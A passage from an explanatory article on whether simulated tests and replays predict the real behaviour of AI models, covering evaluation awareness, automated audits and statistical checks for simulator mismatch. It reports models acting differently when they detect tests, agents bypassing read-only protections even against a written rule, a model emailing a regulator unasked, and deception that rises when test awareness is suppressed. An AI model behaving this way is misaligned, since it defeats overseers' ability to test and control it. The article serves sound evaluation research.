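OpenAI studied its own models with private conversations and its own graders, so outsiders can't repeat the main analysis and would need another source of conversations. Selective reporting is less of a worry because the team published its failed hypothesis and the corrections that weakened its case.

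One candidate is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting predictions had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for predictions from recent private conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful as a rough guide, but a developer choosing between two similar models would still make many mistakes.

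Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the team hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found a similar small increase across a larger set of models. But for concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, probably because it is hard to tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

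WildChat is also a poor source for behaviour that involves tools or longer tasks. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for six categories connected to such tasks were about 37 times as large as for the others. The size of this difference is uncertain, because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include those six.

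Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models made by four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, which simulates adversarial conversations, the two methods produced almost identical rankings (Spearman correlation 0.97). Both methods may be detecting a general tendency to behave safely. But Petri's average scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, in which case we can infer little from the agreement about rare and serious failures.

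An OpenAI model judging OpenAI's products might also favour them. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with a different judge, o3, and only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check can't rule out a preference that both judges share.

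## What if the model can tell that it is in a simulation?

A language model can respond to the fact that it is in a simulation, whereas a robot that slides along a simulated wall responds only to the faulty physics. If every file on a supposed company's server has the same creation time and the payroll clerk is named Jane Doe, the model may infer that no real person will read its answer and behave differently as a result. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a score wrong even if the simulator gets everything relevant to the task right, because the clue may have nothing to do with the task.

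The size of the error varies between configurations. Suppose that a configuration misbehaves at a rate a when it takes its situation for a test and at a rate b when it doesn't. If it takes a share p of simulated cases and a share q of real cases for tests, and the simulator has no other faults, then

S = p · a + (1 − p) · b

V = q · a + (1 − q) · b

δ = S − V = (p − q)(a − b)

The discrepancy is zero if the model can't tell simulated cases from real ones (p = q) or behaves the same either way (a = b). Otherwise, the discrepancy depends on how well the model detects tests and how much it then changes its behaviour.

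In an invented example, a company compares two system prompts for the same model to find which one makes it misbehave less often. With either prompt, the model recognises 90% of simulated cases as tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests.

| System prompt | Misbehaviour when it detects a test | Misbehaviour otherwise | Simulated rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
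| B | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 9.6% |

The company chooses B, which misbehaves more than twice as often as A in real use. A search could make this worse. If a change to B helped the model recognise every simulated case, its misbehaviour rate in simulation would fall from 1.9% to 1.0%, and the search would keep the change even though it would not help any customer.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that have merely overfitted to patterns in tests from models that use the clues to pursue different objectives in different settings. The two kinds of model look the same during the test, and the formula applies to both.

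### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may detect a test without mentioning it, and may detect or mention one without changing its behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures unprompted awareness by looking for mentions of a test in a model's reasoning or output, and prompted awareness by asking the model to distinguish tests from real use. Mentions are easy to count, but the count depends on the test. Zvi Mowshowitz's article *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found more stated awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, although data from Anthropic's auditing tool suggested the opposite.

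Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal of evaluation awareness in six open models. They built a probe, a direction in the model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer of every model, the probe separated real users' prompts from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.) At least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark gave no sign of awareness. The probe barely predicted which responses did, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six a random direction did better. Either the models seldom mention what they detect, or the probe partly measures something else.

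*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 open models, 24 of which recognised test transcripts better than chance. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, while people scored 0.819 in earlier research. When the team varied a prompt's format independently of its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, so some models had mostly been recognising exam-style formatting. Only one of 15 correlations between the study's measures was significant. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may detect tests more reliably.

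A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in test-like settings. They regenerated parts of the reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. The researchers deliberately used models with this habit, so the result does not show that such behavior is common.

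*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* reports that similar models normally mentioned the test in nearly all cases where they acted on it, but often didn't when they had to answer without reasoning. A developer comparing a reasoning configuration with a faster one that doesn't reason could therefore find no mention of the test in the faster one's transcripts, even though the test still affected its behavior.

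### What OpenAI measured on GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues also checked how much their replays of old conversations, described in the previous section, looked like tests. They compared the replays with real conversations and with traditional tests, including mathematics exams, coding benchmarks and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in all three settings.

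| Signal counted | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate call to GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning says that this is an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers how the oversight process works ("metagaming") | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real conversations largely came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. In the replays, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates.

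If the detector recognised exactly the cases that GPT-5.2 recognises while working, p − q would be at least 93 points for the traditional tests and at most about 9 for the replays. For prompt B in the example, where a and b differ by 9 points, replaying real conversations would cut the discrepancy from more than 8 points to less than 1.

But the detector read finished transcripts and had to decide whether each was a test. A model busy fixing code may never consider whether it is in a test, so a detection rate of 99% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 adapted its behaviour in 99% of tests. The figures don't measure a − b. A monitor judged that awareness affected decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays, but it relied on the model's written reasoning and didn't compare behaviour with and without awareness.

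The averages could also hide a problem in the cases that matter most. Many kinds of misbehaviour occur in fewer than one reply in a thousand. If GPT-5.2 mistook most replays for real conversations but became suspicious in the few that offered a chance to do serious harm, the overall detection rate would hardly change, but the forecast for that harm could be far too low. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas an unreleased model would continue an older model's, which might give it another clue that it is in a simulation.

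### Audits in which one model plays the surroundings

Ordinary conversations contain few opportunities to sabotage a company's code or leak its secrets. To see what a model would do with such an opportunity, developers use automated audits, in which one language model invents a situation and plays everything except the model under test. Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used for their held-out tests, works like this:

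1. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to test, such as whether the model hides a mistake from its employer.
2. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user.
3. When the model under test calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. A judge model scores the finished transcript for misbehaviour.

The auditor has to invent every file, log and email convincingly. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to help it. One is to use more computation for each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts four versions of the action, a copy of the model under test criticises each one, and the auditor revises it. The copy then keeps either the draft or the revision, whichever looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions compete in a knockout tournament.

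The other method, DISH, runs the model under test inside real coding-agent software, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine. The auditor still controls what the model sees.

To measure realism, a copy of the model under test compares an audit with a real transcript and picks the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit 50% of the time.

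| Model under test | General audits | With extra computation | Coding audits | With real agent software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the methods gave the best result for every model in the coding audits, but the models still usually recognised the audit. Some of the gains from extra computation may be specific to this measure, because the same model chose the auditor's actions and judged the result. Real agent software alone produced statistically significant improvements only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

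Part of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, since few real users give a coding agent a chance to copy itself to another server. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore started some audits with the first message of a real Claude Code session and compared them with the rest of that session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached 20%, so the simulated surroundings revealed the audit even when the task was genuine.

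Revision reduced stated awareness much more than it improved realism. In an experiment with 11 rounds of revision, Opus 4.7's score for stated awareness fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%, but the model still picked the real transcript in 89% of comparisons. A developer who monitored only the model's statements would have thought that it could no longer tell it was in a simulation.

More realistic audits also changed how the models compared. With extra computation, measured misbehaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, after the auditor confronted it with blatant wrongdoing and left it nobody to report to. The realistic audits never created that situation. They hid harmful requests in routine work instead, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with these more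 often. The change in ranking therefore came at least partly from different scenarios, and doesn't by itself show that any model had been behaving well for the test.

### Can an audit start from a real session?

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, reduce how much an auditor has to invent. They cut a real coding session at a natural point and have the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a situation of interest. In one situation, an edit fails because the file is read-only, and the audit tests whether the agent will override the protection. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits across 100 sessions, three situations and three models.

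A judge model compared 90 of the audits with other real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time and Petri audits built from scratch 29% of the time. No model said outright that it was in a test. A scan marked five of the 900 audits as uncertain, compared with one of the 100 original sessions.

The near tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because each audit transcript shares its real beginning with its source. A judge that relied mainly on the beginning would score both alike, however clumsy the continuation. The judge was also DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had played the auditor, rather than a copy of the model under test. It picked from-scratch audits 29% of the time, compared with at most 14% for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Ahlqvist and colleagues' general audits. The 42% therefore doesn't show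 that a stronger model would fail to notice the change. Every session also began with a Claude model's work, although none of the three models under test was a Claude model.

The method can still show how a setting affects behaviour. Without a rule about read-only files, the models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. When Lim and Neo added a project instruction against bypassing it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13. A developer could use this comparison to decide whether a written rule is enough or the system also needs a technical block.

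### Does awareness change behaviour?

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this in a task that measures whether a model's own values bias its answers. Adding a sentence that described the prompt as part of an evaluation made the models mention testing more often and greatly reduced the bias.

Nayan and colleagues tested different framings of harmful requests on 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Because compliance fell in both cases, it is unclear whether the models behaved better because they expected to be assessed. They may have treated both statements as reasons for caution, or they may not have believed that the situation was real.

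A model's behavior also depends on the kind of test it suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model look more dangerous as well as safer.

Researchers can also steer a model by changing its internal activity instead of its prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model then mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported more covert harmful behaviour after researchers removed awareness of being tested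 and less after they added it.

Anthropic repeated the suppression test on later models. It found modest increases in some forms of misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Deception rose more in the test of Opus 4.7 than in tests of earlier models.

Steering may exaggerate the effect of awareness, because it can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested this on the open model QwQ-32B. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at the level usual in the rest of the reasoning almost eliminated mentions of tests. Interventions on these neurons also made the model refuse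 fewer harmful requests.

The missing statements explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. When the team preserved the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, although the model still rarely mentioned tests. So, at least in this model, about half of the apparent effect of awareness came from interfering with refusal itself. Unstated awareness may explain some of the rest.

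Feng and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. The model's outputs mentioned tests about equally often after training on example answers and after training on preferences, but much more often after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. So a developer who chooses between such versions by refusal rate is comparing models that may differ in how readily they recognise the test.

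### Would more realistic tests be enough?

If a model can't distinguish simulated cases from real ones, p equals q and the discrepancy disappears, no matter how the model would behave if it detected a test. This is a strong argument for making simulations realistic, because the developer then doesn't have to understand the model's motives or internal activity. OpenAI's replays suggest that this level of realism is achievable for ordinary conversations.

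Keeping the model from suspecting a simulation is much harder for rare and dangerous situations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. A perfect copy of an office network won't prevent suspicion if an email revealing the director's crimes is stored next to an unprotected password. A more ordinary task would arouse less suspicion, but it might also remove the temptation the developer wanted to study. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-5.5, whose audits scored 0.88 out of 1 for following the researcher's instructions before the extra computation and 0.73 after it.

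The same paper on unverbalized awareness found that deleting system-prompt instructions to reflect eliminated awareness, even in capable models. This helps make tests less suspicious but complicates the choice between prompts. If one candidate contains such an instruction and another doesn't, the same scenario may look like a test under only one of them.

A developer could instead run each finalist at two levels of realism. In the example, prompt B's simulated rate is 1.9% when the model recognises 90% of cases as simulated. If more realistic scenarios reduced recognition to 40%, B's rate would rise to 6.4%, while prompt A's would stay at 4.0%. Extending a straight line through B's two results to the real recognition rate of 5% would give the correct rate of 9.6%. This works only if the added realism affects only recognition, and Ahlqvist and colleagues' realistic audits also changed the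 requests.

Even a model that can't recognise any of the available tests might change its behaviour when it sees a clue that no test contains. For example, an agent might behave honestly until it can confirm that a bank has really transferred money, and a simulator can't safely allow real transfers. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* argues more generally that a finite set of behavioural tests can't identify a policy that depends on such clues.

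## Which tests reveal that a simulator no longer tracks reality?

Simulated scores look much the same whether or not the simulator still matches reality, so a developer has to test for a mismatch separately. The tests differ mainly in how much real data they need.

| Real data needed | Tests | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Swap the simulator; vary its parameters | The choice depends on a doubtful assumption |
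| Records of real cases, without outcomes | Train a classifier; measure the discrepancy; look for cases outside the simulated range | Simulated cases differ from real ones |
| Real outcomes | Paired trials; checks of predicted rates; continuous monitoring | The scores themselves are wrong |

### Tests without real data

A developer with several simulators can run the same configurations in each and check whether the same configuration wins every time. If the winner changes, at least one simulator ranks the configurations incorrectly, and the developer's choice depends on which simulator they used.

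In tests of conversational agents, the easiest thing to swap is the language model that plays the user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) changed only the simulated user for a GPT-5.5 agent, which moved the agent's mean reward from 0.644 to 0.796. Seshadri and colleagues made the same kind of swap on τ-bench. Three of their user models gave success rates within about 4 points of one another, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a higher rate, which someone who tried only those three would have missed. The team recommends reporting results for several user models.

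A small standard deviation across user models can hide a larger gap between two of them. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and consult a simulated user, the agent completed 39.2% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5, a gap of more than 5 points. The paper describes its simulator as stable because task completion had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across user models. All three comparisons used a single agent, so they show that the score changes but not whether the ranking does.

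Two simulators can also agree for the wrong reasons. On the telecom tasks in *UserProxyBench*, the agent earned the same reward, 0.947, whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini simulated the user, although the two models scored 0.474 and 0.737 for how well they played the user. In another successful telecom case, a simulated user said it was turning off airplane mode, but the phone stayed in airplane mode.

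Agreement between simulators is even weaker evidence if they share an error. Replacing one simulated user with another won't reveal the excessive cooperation that Zhou and colleagues found in language models. A swap is more informative if the simulators work differently, for example if one follows a script and the other learned from real conversations.

Cosmologists have used swaps on a larger scale. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard et al., 2025) estimates properties of the universe by comparing one observed map of galaxies with thousands of simulated maps, each summarised by 3,677 statistics. The team made 500 maps with their usual simulator and 500 with one that places galaxies differently, using the same cosmological parameters. Some statistics differed by up to 12 standard deviations. The team discarded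 every statistic that differed by more than one standard deviation, just under half of the total. This made the estimates much more consistent, even on a third simulator not used in the selection.

However, the real map still looked unlike the simulated ones. Several neural networks that performed equally well on simulated maps gave clearly different estimates for the real map. Pierre and colleagues therefore treat passing a swap test as necessary but not sufficient.

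If only one simulator is available, the developer can vary its parameters. In an earlier example, one prompt resolved 80% of simulated cases in five turns and another resolved 90% in 40 turns, but the simulated customers never left early. If a share x of the remaining customers leaves at each turn, the two prompts do equally well when

0.8 · (1 − x)⁵ = 0.9 · (1 − x)⁴⁰

which gives x = 0.34%. The developer doesn't need to know the exact rate, only whether more than about one customer in 300 leaves at each turn. This kind of test tells a developer which real quantity to measure first. It can't reveal an error in something that the simulator has no parameter for.

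### Comparing simulated cases with real ones

Records of real use allow more direct tests, even if nobody knows which cases ended well. One method trains a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones:

1. Collect equal numbers of real and simulated conversations with the same configuration.
2. Train the classifier on half of them.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If the conversations are indistinguishable, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 200 conversations in the second half, accuracy would exceed about 56% by chance less than 5% of the time.

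*DIAL* (2025) describes a classifier that reads the whole conversation and makes a new prediction after every user message. It can pick up patterns such as repeated phrases or unnatural changes of topic. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) measures features of the conversation and feeds them to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The features that best separated people from τ²-bench's simulated users were about style and pacing, such as the share of short messages and how much message length varied. This simpler classifier lets the developer see which features it relied on.

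People can also do the classifying. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw one real and one simulated dialogue for the same user profile and tried to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose language model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time when a model trained with the paper's method did. The test used 500 sessions, so the margin of error is about 4 points. The annotators could therefore distinguish this simulator from real users little if at all, although a trained classifier might find differences they missed.

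The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference without a classifier. Like the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation, it uses a kernel k to measure how similar two cases are. If x and x′ are random real cases, and y and y′ are random simulated cases, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

If the simulator is perfect, a real case resembles a simulated one as much, on average, as it resembles another real one, so the terms in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) cancel and the MMD is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only if the real and simulated distributions are identical.

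For a simple example, let k be 1 if two messages are both short (at most three words) or both longer, and 0 otherwise. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Two human messages therefore match with probability 0.29² + 0.71² = 0.5882. The probability is 0.9802 for two of GPT-4o's messages and 0.7058 for one of each, so

MMD² = 0.5882 + 0.9802 − 2 × 0.7058 = 0.1568

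Real and simulated cases would differ somewhat by chance even if the simulator were perfect. To allow for this, the developer repeatedly compares two sets of simulated cases and finds the value that their MMD exceeds only 5% of the time. If the MMD between real and simulated cases is above that value, the test signals a mismatch.

### Are real cases outside the simulated range?

Many of these tests come from simulation-based inference, in which scientists run a simulator with many parameter values to find which ones could have produced their observations. If none could have, the simulator is misspecified, and the estimates may be badly wrong.

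Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, recommend starting with histograms of the simulated data to see whether the real observation falls within their range. This check is quick but can miss unusual combinations of features. Suppose simulated customers always write long messages about complicated problems and short ones about simple problems. A real customer who explains a complicated problem in three-word fragments is within the simulated range on both features, but the simulator never produces that combination. A more thorough check estimates the probability density of the simulated data and tests whether it is exceptionally low at the real observation.

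The result also depends on which features the developer compares. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Huang, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulator that produces only bell-shaped data, while the real data are skewed. The simulator can match the real mean and variance, so comparing those two statistics does not reveal the mismatch. Adding skewness to the comparison reveals it.

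Checking more features also produces more false alarms. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, propose a way to run many tests and correct for their number:

1. Create many distorted versions of the simulator, each with a specific change.
2. For each distortion, test whether it explains the real data better than the original simulator does, and note the smallest p-value.
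3. Run the same set of tests on many data sets from the original simulator, noting the smallest p-value each time.
4. Calculate how often the original simulator produces a p-value as small as the one for the real data.

For a customer-service simulator, the distortions might include customers leaving early, forgetting their order number or changing their minds. If the overall result is significant, the distortion with the strongest evidence suggests what to fix.

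### How many real observations does a test need?

In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues tested how reliably the MMD detects a faulty simulator. They used a simulator of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany and a neural network that compressed each time series into 192 numbers. They removed one part of the simulator at a time and measured how often the test detected the change at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

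| Part removed | Detected with one series | With two | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-health interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| How infections become reported cases | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| The "carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

Five series were enough to detect every change almost every time. Detection fell from 99.8% to 95.8% when a second series was added, which suggests that the detection rates are only approximate.

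The team then ran the test on the real German figures from March 1 to April 21, 2020. The MMD was well below the alarm threshold, and they concluded that the simulator was well specified for this period. This evidence is weak because, with only one real series, the test would have missed the absence of the carrier stage 37% of the time, and it might miss subtler errors more often. A developer whose simulator passes such a test should therefore introduce a defect that would matter and report how often the test detects it with the same amount of data.

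### Why a detectable difference may not matter

A developer with thousands of conversations has the opposite problem, because even trivial differences will be statistically significant. Suppose that the best possible classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of real and simulated records. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the records contain everything that determines them, then

|δ| ≤ 2a − 1

A classifier accuracy of 52% limits the discrepancy to 4 points, but an accuracy of 98% limits it only to 96 points, which is almost no limit. A real classifier may be worse than the best possible one, and then even 52% gives no guarantee.

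The bound is so loose at high accuracy because a classifier can use differences that don't affect the score. In an extreme case from *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a classifier that could read the assistant's replies separated real and simulated conversations perfectly, because the two sets used different assistants. This revealed nothing about the simulated users, so the researchers showed the classifier only the users' messages.

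Even a common fault in the simulated user may barely affect the average score. In *UserProxyBench*, the most common fault was giving information too early, which occurred 480 times. The agent's success rate was only 4 points lower in cases with this fault than in cases without it. When the simulated user departed from its goal, which happened less often, the success rate was 52 points lower. Other differences between the cases may explain part of these gaps.

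A fault with a small average effect can still affect which configuration looks best. Early disclosure might help a prompt that acts at once and make no difference to a prompt that asks questions first. The developer can run both prompts with and without the fault to see whether the difference in their performance changes.

### Why an undetected difference may matter

In Zhou and colleagues' study of planted defects, the simulated user that favoured one agent changed the agents' ranks, but none of the three existing sets of metrics detected the defect.

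Rare cases can also escape detection. If 2% of real customers have a kind of problem that the simulator never produces, even the best possible classifier might be only 51% accurate on an equal mix of real and simulated conversations. Distinguishing that from the 50% expected from guessing would take about 15,000 test conversations. Yet if one prompt always fails with these customers and another handles them as well as it handles other customers, the difference could reverse a one-point lead that the first prompt had in simulation.

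A range test could find the same problem with far less data. A sample of 150 real conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one of these customers, and one is enough to show that the simulator is incomplete. But the developer has to check the customer's type of problem rather than, say, message length.

Schmitt and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simple statistical example. The test missed changes to the simulator's spread and noise when their network summarised each data set in two numbers, but detected both when it used four. Those changes hardly affected the two-number version's estimates but made the four-number version's less accurate. An error that a test misses can therefore be harmless for one use of the simulator but might matter for another.

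All these comparisons also depend on which configuration produced the real records. If the current assistant never asks for a photograph, its records can't show how customers would respond if it did. The next section covers this limitation.

### How many real trials detect a wrong score?

Only real outcomes show directly whether a score is wrong. In the earlier example of five customer-service configurations, configuration A succeeded in 80% of simulated cases and 72% of real ones. Simulated runs are cheap, so we can treat the 80% as known exactly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about

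n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V(1 − V)/δ²

real trials, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With V = 0.72 and δ = 0.08, this is about 247 trials. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number.

Paired trials can reduce the number. The developer runs the same case once in the simulator and once in reality, then tests whether the average difference is zero. If the two results differ in a share d of cases, the number of pairs needed is about

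n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²)/δ²

| How simulated and real results relate | Share that differ, d | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every real success is also a simulated success | 8% | about 91 |
| Pairing makes no difference | 20.8% | about 247 |
| The results are unrelated | 36.8% | about 444 |

In the best case, the only disagreements are the 8% of cases that succeed in the simulator and fail in reality, so about 91 pairs are enough. That number is slightly low because the formula uses a normal approximation and 91 pairs would contain only about seven disagreements. An exact test would need 98 pairs. If the simulated and real results are unrelated, pairing makes the test worse, because each simulated run adds noise that the known simulated average of 80% doesn't have. The developer could then ignore the pairing and compare the real results with that average.

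Paired trials also show where the simulator goes wrong. If a refund succeeds in simulation but fails in reality, the developer can compare the two records and see whether the user, a tool or the scorer caused the difference. OpenAI applied the same idea to rates of misbehaviour when it replayed a released model on its own conversations to isolate errors in its replay environment.

A correct average can hide errors that cancel, so the developer should also check the predicted rate for each type of case. Suppose the simulator predicts success in 90 of 100 refunds and 70 of 100 bookings, but the real system succeeds in 80 of each. The predicted and actual totals are both 160, but the refund result is 3.3 standard errors below its prediction and the booking result is 2.2 above. A search using this simulator would overestimate the benefit of improving bookings, because the simulator predicts more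 failed bookings than really occur.

### Monitoring without a fixed sample size

After release, results arrive one at a time, and a developer will want to look at them before all 247 are in. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every case is a mistake, because it will eventually give a false alarm even if the simulator is exactly right. A betting test avoids this, as in the PACE rule for accepting changes. The version below tests whether configuration A's real success rate has reached the simulated 80%, and works best if the true rate is 72%:

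1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Multiply the stake by 1.4 after each failure and by 0.9 after each success.
3. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

The factor 1.4 is the failure rate of 28% divided by the predicted 20%, and 0.9 is the success rate of 72% divided by the predicted 80%. If the prediction is right, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, as with PACE. If the true success rate is 72%, the alarm comes after about 170 cases on average.

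*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes betting as a faster way to gather evidence than adding up the excess failures. The speed depends on choosing good factors. Factors designed for a fall to 72% will take much longer to detect a fall to 78%, and may never do so.

The betting test is slow to detect drift that begins late. If the simulator is right for the first 500 cases, the stake typically shrinks to about 0.0002. If the success rate then falls to 72%, the test needs more than 600 further cases to raise an alarm. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced for industrial quality control in 1954, avoids this problem with one change to the betting test. Whenever the stake falls below 1, the developer resets it to 1. CUSUM is usually described in an equivalent form, in which the developer adds the logarithms of the factors and resets the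 sum to zero whenever it becomes negative.

| Case | Result | Betting stake | CUSUM stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.90 | 1.00 (reset) |
| 2 | Failure | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Success | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| 4 | Failure | 1.59 | 1.76 |
| 5 | Failure | 2.22 | 2.47 |

With the same threshold of 20, CUSUM detects the fall to 72% after roughly 120 cases, no matter how long the simulator was right beforehand. But it does not limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, and if nothing changes, false alarms occur roughly every 1,200 cases. A higher threshold makes them rarer but delays detection.

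*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a general way to turn a sequential test into a detector of change by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. CUSUM does the same with bets, since its stake always equals that of the most successful bet. The paper's monitor also tolerates small increases in the error rate. It raises an alarm only if the lower confidence limit for the current rate exceeds the upper confidence limit for the original rate by more than a chosen amount. If customers started writing shorter messages but failures did not increase, this monitor would ignore the change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) likewise argues that harmless changes should not trigger a costly response.

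These monitors require the outcome of each case, which may take weeks to arrive if the evidence is a complaint or a returned product. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies models that keep updating after release, proposes a version that uses the model's uncertainty instead of real outcomes. This version gives earlier warnings if the model becomes less certain when it makes more mistakes, but it could fail to detect a model that becomes confidently wrong.

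### AutoScout's switching rule

A search can also test its simulator as it goes. Shong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScout*, search for settings that make the training or running of AI models faster, such as how to divide the work among processors. There are up to about 30,000 possible configurations. Four simple statistical models predict how long each one takes, and the search combines their predictions, giving more weight to models that did better on held-out data. The rule for checking the predictions has three steps:

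1. At fixed intervals, run selected configurations on real hardware.
2. Calculate the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average of |predicted cost − measured cost|/measured cost.
3. If the error exceeds a threshold, stop using the simulators and measure all later configurations on real hardware, starting with those that looked best in simulation.

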